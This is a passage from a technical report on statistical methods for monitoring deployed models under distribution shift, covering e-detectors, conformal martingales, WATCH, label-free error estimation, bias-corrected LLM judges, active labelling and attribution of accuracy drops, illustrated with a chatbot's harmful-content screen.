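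The result was similar on real changes over time. One dataset contained satellite images of land use, and the model was trained on the first 11 years and tested on the next five. The risk fell slightly in the second year before rising steeply, but the method did not depend on the change being steady. Another dataset came from a ship's gas turbine whose compressor slowly wore out.

Timans and colleagues note that the guarantee holds over time for each threshold separately, but not across thresholds. With 60 safe thresholds and a 10% false alarm probability for each, an average of up to six may drop out by mistake. The guarantee does not cover a user who keeps switching to whichever surviving threshold looks best.

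Survival is also weak evidence that a threshold is safe. If a threshold's true miss rate is 6% and the limit is 5%, even the best bet takes about 3,000 labelled answers to reach \$20. A company that always picks the least strict survivor will tend to pick a threshold like this one. If the data are stable, the company could reverse the bets so that each gambler tries to prove that the risk is below the limit. A threshold that passed would then remain safe. If the data may shift in unknown ways, no such test can guarantee future safety.

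### Changes that come late

Suppose the screen misses 4% of harmful answers for a year, during which reviewers label 3,650 of them, and then starts to miss 10%. Because the running risk still includes the first year, it passes 5% only after reviewers label another 730, which takes 73 days at the same rate. No test of the running risk can properly raise an alarm before then.

A gambler who tests the risk at every step faces the delay described earlier, because the gambler must first win back the losses from the good year. If the stake doubles the wealth at each miss, this takes about 440 days. Timans and colleagues show that their worst-case delay also grows with the time before the change.

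Their adaptive stake avoids much of the loss because it falls to zero while the average loss is below the limit. But if that average covers the whole history, the gambler does not bet again until the average passes 5%, which again takes about 73 days. Basing the stake on recent answers shortens this delay and keeps the test valid, but deleting old losses from the wealth would void the guarantee. Timans and colleagues use sliding windows to make their monitors more responsive, and warn that short windows raise the chance of false alarms.

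A more systematic solution is to start a new test at every step. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm as soon as any of these tests rejects. The average run length is then at least $1/\delta$, by a result of Lorden's.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, add up the evidence instead. Imagine that a new gambler arrives with \$1 before every labelled answer and all of them make the same bet. Their total wealth follows

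$$S_n=(S_{n-1}+1)\big(1+\nu_n(\ell_n-\alpha)\big),\qquad S_0=0.$$

After $n$ answers the gamblers have put in \$$n$ between them. If the bets are not favourable, their expected total is at most \$$n$, and at any stopping time it is at most the expected number of answers up to that time. A process with this property is an e-detector. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches $A$, the average run length, which is the expected number of answers before a false alarm, is therefore at least $A$. Replacing $S_{n-1}+1$ by the larger of $S_{n-1}$ and 1 counts only the richest gambler and gives a version of CUSUM for losses with an unknown distribution.

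To average at most one false alarm in four years, the company would set $A$ to 14,600. A gambler who arrives when the miss rate jumps to 10%, and whose money doubles at each miss, reaches that sum alone after about 465 answers, or a month and a half. The single gambler takes 440 days, whereas this delay is the same however long the good spell lasted. The other gamblers' money can only make the alarm sound earlier.

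Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They looked for a rise in the team's average points difference from −1 or worse to above +1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. They otherwise assumed only that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes e-detectors as the first methods with a proven average run length for many problems of this kind.

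Under the weaker guarantee, with $A$ = 14,600, the probability of a false alarm in the first year is only proven to be at most 25%. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* how to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below $\delta$ by giving later gamblers less money, so that together they bring at most \$1.

With their suggested amounts, a gambler who arrives after a year starts with about two millionths of a dollar. Reaching \$20 then takes about 780 answers, compared with 465 under the weaker guarantee. For a gambler who arrives after ten years, it takes about 920, since the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time. Saha and Ramdas also remove the need for a fixed limit. Their method tests every distribution that the data might have followed throughout, and raises an alarm only when the evidence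 against all of them is strong, so it can detect a change in either direction without knowing the rate before or after.

### Conformal tests for any change

Another family of methods tests whether anything about the cases has changed, rather than testing a stated risk as all the methods above do. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the use of these methods to detect changes dates to a 2005 paper by Ho.

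A conformal p-value ranks a new case's strangeness among earlier cases. If each case joins the comparison set after its own test, and ties are broken at random, the p-values of exchangeable cases are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with \$1 can bet against uniformity by multiplying the wealth by $1.5-p$ after each case. A strange case with a p-value of 0.02 gives a factor of 1.48, an ordinary one with 0.9 gives 0.6, and the average over uniform p-values is exactly 1. The wealth is called a conformal test martingale, and if the cases are exchangeable, the probability that it ever reaches \$20 is at most 5%.

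In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed using such a martingale to decide when to retrain a model. Their betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, starts with a third of the money on small p-values, a third on large ones and a third held back, then redistributes a small fraction of the money at every step. In one experiment, three martingales rose sharply soon after the data changed and reached about $10^{70}$.

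Podkopaev and Ramdas object that a departure from exchangeability may be harmless. They simulated a classifier for two overlapping classes and changed the class frequencies. Two slow changes produced similar martingales, although one left the error rate acceptable and the other made it much worse. This happened even though the strangeness score used the true labels. Only abrupt changes reliably led to an alarm.

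They also found that the martingales could miss a harmful shift entirely. If the shift has already happened when monitoring begins, the new cases are exchangeable with one another, so none looks unusual. Starting with 100 cases from before the shift helped, but most runs still missed a rise of more than 10 points in the error rate. Even after a detection, the wealth may fall again as the changed data become typical.

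A company can partly avoid the late-start problem by including its calibration set in the comparison from the beginning. The objection about benign shifts is harder to answer, because a test of exchangeability is supposed to detect them.

### How WATCH separates the shifts

Prinster and colleagues changed the hypothesis so that their system, WATCH, allows the inputs to change as long as the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. WATCH runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs and is based on how far each new one lies from its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones. When this martingale passes a set level, WATCH starts using a classifier to estimate importance weights. It then uses the weighted cases to calculate p-values for the second martingale, which also uses the labels. After a mild covariate shift, the weighted p-values should still be uniform, so the second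 martingale should not tend to grow.

The combination of signals suggests a cause. If only the input martingale rises, WATCH treats the shift as benign and adapts the model's prediction intervals. If both rise, the inputs have moved too far for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale rises, the likely cause is a concept shift.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The coverage of the original intervals rose above the 90% target, so the change was harmless, but an ordinary conformal martingale still raised an alarm. WATCH narrowed the intervals, kept coverage near 90% and raised no alarm. In a test with brightened photographs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm over a slight change in fewer than half the images. WATCH raised one only at the strongest setting, when 30% of the images were still clean.

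For concept shifts, they compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's tests of the risk. The table gives the average number of cases from the change to the alarm, over 200 runs. The single tests had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the restarted ones had an average run length of 20,000 cases.

| Data | WATCH, single test | Risk, single test | WATCH, restarted | Risk, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
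| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

When each method ran as a single test, WATCH's martingales were at least three times as fast as the risk test. With restarts, the advantage shrank to about 25% on one dataset and 8% on another, and disappeared on the third. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from how a single risk test handles a late change. The risk test also has a harder task, since it must show that the average loss has risen above a bound estimated from separate data, whereas a martingale can grow in response to any change in the pattern of strangeness.

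WATCH's diagnosis of what caused an alarm is less certain than the alarm itself. WATCH tests the hypothesis that the label relation is unchanged and the weights are correct, so poorly estimated weights can also set off the main martingale. If that happens and the input martingale is too insensitive to detect the new inputs, WATCH will report a concept shift that has not occurred. For speed, WATCH also stops adding cases to the comparison set once it begins to adapt, so later p-values share that set and are not exactly independent.

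Prinster and colleagues had to correct the theory as well. The first four versions of their paper stated that weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right. This is false, and the fifth version gives a counterexample with only three observations. (The authors found the gap while using Claude Opus 5 to review the theory.)

The corrected theorem requires bag sufficiency: the next case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. The covariate shifts in the experiments meet this condition because cases are independent within each period, so the reported results stand. The condition would fail for a chatbot if a successful trick prompted a burst of imitations, because the next answer would then depend on what had happened most recently.

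### A change in level or in the scores' meaning

A company can also test a model's stated probabilities by betting against them. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) describes PITMonitor, which calculates where each outcome falls in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the model is well calibrated, these positions are uniformly distributed, so PITMonitor bets against uniformity. On a simulated benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest alternatives, but it took much longer when the drift was local. Such an alarm does not show whether all probabilities are too low by a similar factor, which is easy to correct, or whether the scores no longer distinguish risky cases from safe ones.

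Xu separates these two failures for models that predict which homeowners will repay their mortgages early. When interest rates fall, many more people refinance and the model predicts too few early repayments, although its scores may be as informative as ever. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the model gives a loan. Xu assumes that the true log-odds in month $t$ are

$$\alpha_t+\beta_t\theta.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the general level for the month, and the slope $\beta_t$ measures how strongly repayment follows the score.

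The method removes the level by fixing the number of loans repaid and using only which ones they were. Suppose two loans have stated probabilities of repayment of 1% and 4%, and exactly one is repaid. With a slope of 1, the probability that the second loan is the one repaid is 80%. This probability stays the same if a fall in interest rates doubles the odds for both loans, but drops to 67% if the slope falls to 0.5. Each month therefore gives a likelihood ratio for the slope that does not depend on the level, and the product of these ratios is a gambler's wealth. If an alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, provided the outcomes within a month are independent given the level and the scores. A separate e-detector monitors the level.

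Xu applied both to data from Freddie Mac, which buys US mortgages from lenders, with 20,000 loans a month from January 2016 to August 2025. One model was retrained every January and the other stayed as it was in 2015. The level monitor raised an alarm for both models in January 2018, while the test for a slope below the tolerated minimum never did. On this evidence, anyone using these models should have adjusted the level and kept the scores. The monthly AUC would have been harder to interpret, because it varied even with the slope fixed. When Xu held the slope constant and redrew which loans were repaid, the retrained model's AUC still had 70% of its observed variance (95% interval 48% to 100%).

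A third monitor starts a new confidence sequence for the slope each month and raises an alarm when the sequences have no value in common. It reported a fall in the slope for the unchanged model in April 2018. This need not contradict the other test, because a slope can fall and remain within tolerance. The monitor reported a rise for the retrained model in August 2019, but that direction is doubtful because the average slope was lower after that month than before it. The slope also differs somewhat from the ranking, since doubling every log-odds would halve the slope without changing the order of the loans.

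Ignoring the level makes the monitor slow to detect a change in slope. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, Xu lowered the slope from 1 to 0.55 over a year. A restarted version of the slope test detected the change in 99% of runs, with a median delay of 45 months. A CUSUM chart of the scores took 16 months, but it raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the level had changed.

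## 2022 to 2026: Monitoring with few or no labels

The tests of a model's risk described so far use only labelled cases. The company gets about ten labelled harmful answers a day, but it has the text of every answer immediately. Several methods try to monitor errors from the texts alone, and others combine the texts with a few labels.

### What unlabelled data cannot show

Suppose a new slang phrase appears in a tenth of the chatbot's answers, and the screen lets them all through. The screen is right about all of these answers if the phrase is innocent, but wrong about all of them if it is code for a drug recipe. The texts and scores are the same either way, so no calculation based only on them can show which case holds.

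Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In their simplest construction, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. The old data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new data occupy the even-numbered ones, whose labels are either all 1 or all 0. Both versions count as covariate shift, because no point changes its label. The old and new inputs are so finely interleaved that simple cut-offs cannot separate them. Any trained model's error rates under the two versions add up to 100%, so its error rate is at least 50% in one of them. The theorem is about training a model, but the same two versions show that a model's error rate cannot be reliably estimated without labels for the new data. A model that always answers 0 is wrong on all the new data in one version and on none in the other, so any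 estimate of its error rate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

Learning becomes possible if the old and new inputs are hard to tell apart and some simple classifier does well on both. But checking the second condition requires labels from the new data.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) describe a limit on error estimates in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even if we know the old labelled distribution and the new inputs perfectly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions fully determine how the new labels relate to the inputs. They add that no single method can be right under both covariate shift and label shift.

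For example, the share of answers the screen flags rose from 2.94% to 4.82%, and the data fit two explanations. If this was a label shift, 3% of answers are now harmful and the screen misses 120 in every 100,000 answers, as calculated earlier. If flagged and unflagged answers are each harmful as often as before, only 1.6% of answers are harmful and the screen misses about 39 in every 100,000, almost the same as before the change.

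### Estimates from the model's own confidence

Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about the shift. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates the error rate from the model's confidence, for example the probability it gives to its chosen label. Suppose the model that sorts blocked answers by type of harm gets 8% of 1,000 labelled answers wrong. The company finds the confidence level that 8% of the 1,000 answers fall below, say 0.55. If 14% of this month's answers fall below 0.55, the estimated error rate is 14%.

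Some answers below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong, but the estimate is still correct when these two groups are equal in size. The method sets the threshold so that they are equal on the old data, and assumes that they remain equal on new data.

A second approach trains two models on the same data with different random starting points and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree. This relies on the models' probabilities being well calibrated on the new data, but models calibrated on old data seldom stay calibrated after a shift. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' tests.

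| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, collected anew or redrawn | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

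Thresholded confidence was the best of the three throughout, but its error rose to 11 and 18 points when the classes contained subtypes that the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar kinds of animal. Data often change in this way, and an 18-point error is too large to support any decision about a limit of 5%. Garg and colleagues also built a small artificial example in which the method works perfectly until the range of an informative feature shrinks, after which it overestimates accuracy.

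Two models trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes. If those examples don't include the new slang, both models may wrongly pass it, and their disagreement will stay at zero.

### Alarms without labels

An estimate at one moment does not limit false alarms over time. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) combines label-free estimates with the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. The method trains a second model to predict how large the monitored model's error will be on each case. These predictions are poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors in the paper's first tests on tabular data. But the method only has to separate most of the large errors from the small ones. It uses labelled old data to choose a cut-off that catches as many large errors as possible while keeping false flags below a set share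 of all flags.

Suppose this second model correctly flags large errors in 6% of the old cases and falsely flags another 2%, for a total of 8%. In use, it flags 16% of the new cases. If false flags still make up at most 2% of all new cases, at least 14% of the new cases have large errors. Applying a confidence sequence to this subtraction gives the lower bound that the alarm rule needs.

The assumption that false flags do not become more common can fail simply because the flagged kind of case becomes more common. If such cases become twice as frequent, false flags double to 4 percentage points, and only 12% of the new cases are flagged large errors. Amoukou and colleagues reply that a big violation would require a shift aimed at the rare cases that look difficult but are not, and they found only small violations in realistic data. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. If the second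 model does not recognise a new trick, the flagged share stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

In tests on four datasets with thousands of artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A direct version, which feeds the predicted errors straight into Podkopaev and Ramdas's rule, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data, where models trained in one state in 2014 predicted incomes in other states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts with 2% false alarms, and the direct version detected 1%. Because the method missed about half of these real shifts, it can supplement labels but not replace them.

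*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) covers models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data while in use. This can keep a model useful for longer, but it can also ruin the model without any visible sign. The paper's monitor uses the adapting model's own uncertainty to flag likely errors, so it needs no second model. After each adjustment, it resets the uncertainty cut-off using the same 1,000 old labelled cases.

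Their assumption is weaker than Amoukou and colleagues', because unflagged errors can offset extra false flags. In the example above, if 3% of cases are unflagged large errors, the true rate is 15%, and the bound of 14% is correct after all.

The monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps when heavy noise covered the images, and raised none on satellite photographs, where the error rate rose but stayed within tolerance. It also detected a model that had collapsed and was assigning every image to one class. Detection was not guaranteed in that case, because the monitor relied on the collapsed model's own outputs.

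Under heavy noise, the monitor's assumption also failed throughout the test for a model that did not adapt. For two methods that adapt only a model's last layer, the uncertainties became so similar that the monitor could not separate good cases from bad, and the alarm failed. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class's typical representation worked better for those two. But a user has to know that uncertainty has failed as a measure before replacing it, and Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labelled data from the new stream.

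### Language models as judges

A company could also use another language model to label the answers. Such a model, usually called an *LLM-as-a-judge*, receives an output with some context and returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists uses for such judges, including comparing models, filtering synthetic data and supplying the rewards for training.

A judge model can read all of the traffic, but it makes errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that judges are sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers, yet most evaluations treat their verdicts as the truth or apply only rough corrections. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes. A monitor that treats verdicts as truth could therefore raise an alarm because a vendor updated the judge.

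Suppose the company wants to know what share of its blocked answers are harmless. The true share is 20%. The judge wrongly calls 10% of the harmless answers harmful and 5% of the harmful ones harmless, so it labels 18% + 4% = 22% of blocked answers harmless. With 100,000 verdicts, the usual 95% interval runs from 21.7% to 22.3% and excludes the true 20%. More verdicts would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 22%.

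If the company knew the judge's true and false positive rates were 90% and 5%, it could recover the true share as (22 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds these rates into its estimate. Uncertainty about them then matters more than the number of verdicts. If the company knows only that the false positive rate is between 3% and 7%, the corrected share lies between 18% and 22%, however many answers the judge reads.

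### A correction from a few true labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, measure the judge's bias on a small random sample with true labels, and subtract it. Let $f(x)$ be the machine label, $y$ the true one, $n$ the number of cases with true labels and $N$ the much larger number without. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde x_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big).$$

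The first average has expected value $E[f]$ and the second has expected value $E[y]-E[f]$, so their sum has expected value $E[y]$, however bad the judge is. In the example, the first average is about 22% and the second is about −2%.

The method is older than its name. Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

The judge's quality affects only the precision. Since the two samples are independent, the variance of the estimate is

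$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y-f)}{n},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)}{n}$$

for the true labels alone. When $N$ is very large, the judge helps if $\mathrm{Var}(y-f)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(y)$. Expanding the first of these shows that this requires a correlation between verdicts and true labels above $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_y)$, where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_y$ are their standard deviations. If the two are equally spread out, the correlation must exceed one half. A judge that overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because a constant adds nothing to the variance.

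Using a poor judge can make the estimate worse than using none. Multiplying both machine terms by a suitable weight $\lambda$ fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the machine labels are biased. The best weight for large $N$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, which reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.5 therefore reduces the number of labels needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%.

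The table applies this to the blocked answers, with 500 true labels and 100,000 machine labels. The true labels alone give a standard error of 1.8 points.

| Errors of the judge on harmful / harmless answers | Share from the judge alone (truth: 20%) | Standard error, full weight | Standard error, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 22% | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |
| 15% / 10% | 30% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
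| 40% / 40% | 44% | 2.6 points | 1.8 points |

With the first judge, 500 labels give the same precision as more than 1,300 labels would without it. With the last judge, the company loses precision if it gives the judge full weight, and gains almost none even at the best weight.

In practice, the company has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, and error in that estimate can outweigh the method's benefit. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier claim, that the weighted method always improves on the labels alone, holds only as the number of labels grows without limit. With $n$ labels, normally distributed data and unlimited machine labels, the method helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000, so the error matters mainly when labels are very scarce, which is when people most want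 help. Using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the interval also tends to make the interval too narrow. The usual fix is to choose the weight on one half of the labels, apply it to the other half, swap the halves and average the results.

The correction also requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the traffic the judge is now labelling. A correction measured in spring no longer holds in autumn if users have adopted new slang that the judge misreads. The correction also treats the reviewers' labels as the truth, although in a hospital those labels may reflect treatment that a prediction prompted.

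A judge helps least when errors are rare. About 4 in 10,000 of the answers that pass the screen are harmful. Even a judge that flags 90% of these and only 1% of the harmless answers raises about 25 false alarms for every harmful answer, caught or missed. Giving its verdicts full weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by about 25, and even the best weight saves only 3% of the labels.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

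*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and colleagues, uses this estimate in its alarm rule. At each step, the monitor receives a few labelled cases and a larger unlabelled batch, and calculates a corrected risk. It sets the weight on the machine labels using only data from earlier steps, so the estimates stay unbiased. The limit on false alarms then holds regardless of the judge's quality, as long as the cases are independent. However, the corrected values have a wider range than the losses (from −1 to 2 at full weight), which loosens the bound somewhat.

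Each step of the experiments provided 1 labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. In the first experiment, noise gradually covered the images that a small network had to classify, and a larger network supplied the machine labels. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200, and other language models judged its answers. The table gives the approximate step of each event.

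| | Images | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Risk passes the limit | 600 | 280 |
| Alarm with true and machine labels | 760 | 500 |
| Alarm with true labels only | 800 | 530 |
| Alarm with no true labels | None | Not stated |

The monitor without labels was Schirmer and colleagues'. They had designed it for models that adapt, which this network did not do.

The machine labels shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 in the first test (20%) and from 250 to 220 in the second (12%). At one true label per step, this saved 40 and 30 true labels. The gain depends on the judge. In the question-answering test, the alarm came at step 509 with the weakest judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, which cuts the delay by about a third. With the weight fixed at 1, the weakest judge saved only about two steps. These gains are useful if machine labels cost almost nothing, but the method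 still needs a steady supply of true labels.

Each of these alarms had a permitted false alarm probability of 25%, with 20% for the stream and 5% for the original risk. A company with 20 such monitors could expect up to five false alarms on average. At the 5% level used elsewhere in this report, every delay in the table would be longer.

### Choosing which cases to label

So far the reviewers have labelled a random sample. Active labelling spends their time on the cases where the machine label is most doubtful. Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès developed this idea in 2024 as active statistical inference. Suppose the company sends case $i$ to a reviewer with probability $\pi_i$, and let $\xi_i$ be 1 if it does and 0 if not. The estimate is

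$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\right).$$

Dividing by $\pi_i$ makes up for the cases that nobody labelled. A case with a 1% chance of review is weighted by 100 if a reviewer reads it, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every case has some chance of review. For a given number of labels, the variance is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error on such cases, $\sqrt{E[(y-f)^2\mid x]}$. This requires predicting the error's size but not its direction, and Amoukou and colleagues cite Zrnic and Candès for the observation that size is often easier to predict.

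For rare misses, this works far better than correcting a random sample. The judge described above flags about 1% of the answers that the screen let through, and 3.5% of those flagged are harmful. A reviewer finds one miss per 29 flagged answers, compared with one per 2,500 in a random sample. But a tenth of the misses are among the other 99% of answers, so the company cannot ignore those. With $f$ set to the observed share of harmful answers in each group, the formula assigns 23% of the labels to the flagged answers and 77% to the rest.

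With 10,000 labels, the standard error of the estimated harmful share falls from 0.02 percentage points under random sampling to 0.008. The true share is only 0.04%, so the standard error falls from half of the true share to a fifth. Random sampling would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

This method works poorly when the judge is confidently wrong. If a trick gets harmful answers past both the screen and the judge, the newly missed answers are among those least likely to be reviewed. The estimate remains unbiased, but it depends on a few cases with very large weights, and weeks may pass without one being reviewed. A company can limit the damage by reserving part of its labels, perhaps half, for a purely random sample. It also has to record each answer's probability of review, $\pi_i$, at the time of the draw so that it can weight the reviewed cases correctly. A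 plain average over those cases would greatly overstate the share of harmful answers.

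## 2022 to 2026: Finding out why performance fell

Suppose new labels confirm an alarm by showing that the screen now misses 9% of harmful answers, up from 4%. Lowering the threshold would block more harmless answers in every language, even if the miss rate had risen in only one. To choose a better fix, the company has to know why the rate rose. WATCH's two martingales suggest what kind of shift occurred, but they do not measure how much it raised the miss rate.

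### Three terms that add up to the rise

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the rise in a model's risk into three parts. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of inputs in the old and new data, and $r_p(x)$ and $r_q(x)$ the expected loss on input $x$ in each. If $r_p(x)$ and $r_q(x)$ differ, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. But we can compare them only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

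$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The rise in risk is then

$$\underbrace{E_s[r_p]-E_p[r_p]}_{\text{familiar inputs, now more frequent}}+\underbrace{E_s[r_q-r_p]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{E_q[r_q]-E_s[r_q]}_{\text{rare or unseen inputs}}.$$

The first term is large if the model already did badly on the inputs that the two datasets share. The second measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the inputs held fixed. The third is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before.

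Here is an example with two languages:

| | English | Spanish | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of old harmful answers | 90% | 10% | |
| Share of new harmful answers | 60% | 40% | |
| Share in the shared distribution | 82% | 18% | |
| Old miss rate | 3% | 13% | 4% |
| New miss rate | 3% | 18% | 9% |

The formula gives English 0.9 × 0.6/1.5 = 0.36 and Spanish 0.1 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.08, which rescale to weights of 82% and 18%. On this shared distribution, the screen would miss 4.8% at the old miss rates and 5.7% at the new ones. The three terms are therefore 0.8, 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points, which add up to the 5-point rise. If the chatbot also launched in Brazil, Portuguese answers would have no weight in the shared distribution, so their misses would count only toward the third term.

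A classifier that tells old inputs from new ones again replaces the unknown densities. Each old case's weight is the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new case's weight is the probability that it is old, assuming an even mix of the two. Unlike importance weights, these weights never exceed 1.

Explaining a rise takes more labels than detecting it. With 1,000 labelled harmful answers from each period, the total rise of 5 points has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the rise is clear. The middle term of 0.9 points has a standard error of about 1.0, so the company could not tell whether the relation had changed.

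Cai and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The middle columns give the three terms in percentage points of lost accuracy.

| Training data | More frequent | Changed relation | Rare or unseen | Repair | Accuracy on the new population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
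| West Virginia, without education; used in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education as a feature | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25; used on all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Mostly people up to 25; used on all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the old data | 69% → 80% |

The method correctly separated changed inputs from a changed relation, but it was less reliable at separating the two input terms. The third term is the largest in the last row, which would suggest that an expensive new survey was needed, yet reweighting the old data was enough. Cai and colleagues concede that the division between these two terms is somewhat arbitrary. The method also needs a loss that averages over cases, so it cannot be used with AUC, the measure hospitals usually report.

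### Shapley values over a causal graph

A company may want a more specific cause than "the inputs" or "the relation". *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. The graph splits the joint distribution into parts, one for each variable given its direct causes. In a hospital, these might be the distributions of age, of vital signs given age, and of deaths given both.

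They then treat the parts as players in a cooperative game. The value of a group of players is the change in the model's risk when only those parts take their new form. A player's Shapley value is the change in risk when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the players could join. The Shapley values add up to the total change in risk, and a part that hasn't changed gets zero.

Nobody has data in which only some of the parts changed, so the method reweights the old cases to imitate such data. Classifiers again estimate the new-to-old density ratio for each part in the group, and each case's weight is the product of these ratios. This works only if every kind of case in the new data also occurred in the old data. The method also needs many calculations, since ten parts form 1,024 groups, although approximations can reduce the number.

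In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on intensive-care patients in the Midwest, after removing many of the older ones, and used it on patients in the South. The method attributed 30% of the rise in the model's error to age. Adding older Midwestern patients and retraining removed 37% of the rise, and worked better than retraining with the 250 available Southern patients. This confirms the attribution to age, but nobody knows the correct attribution for the other 70%.

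The result also depends on the graph, which the data generally cannot determine. In the earlier label shift, the misses rose from 40 to 120 per 100,000 answers. If the arrow runs from label to text, only the label frequencies have changed, which accounts for all 80 extra misses. If it runs from text to label, and we distinguish only flagged and unflagged texts, the changed relation between text and label accounts for about 82 and the changed texts for −2. The company would adjust for a higher share of harmful answers under the first graph, but under the second it would suspect that its old labels were out of date and pay for new ones.

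*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) combines reweighting with regression and provides confidence intervals for large samples. These intervals account for sampling error, but the causal interpretation still assumes no unobserved confounding, such as an unrecorded common cause of two variables.

### Many answers from the same data

Even if everyone agrees on the graph, several decompositions fit the same numbers. Here are four ways to split the rise of 5 points in the two-language example:

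| Method | Changed inputs | Changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the inputs first, then the relation | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Change the relation first, then the inputs | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value (the average of both orders) | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Shared distribution | 4.09 | 0.91 |

The changed relation accounts for 10% to 40% of the rise. The estimates differ because the two changes reinforce each other. A higher miss rate in Spanish has a larger effect when more answers are in Spanish.

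The explanation for a drop in accuracy also depends on how the inputs are represented. Cai and colleagues compared two neural networks that classify land use in the same satellite images, treating each network's internal representation of an image as the input. The standard network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images, all of it attributed to changed inputs. The other network, trained to represent old and new images similarly, lost 7.0 points, of which 5.3 were attributed to a changed relation between inputs and labels.

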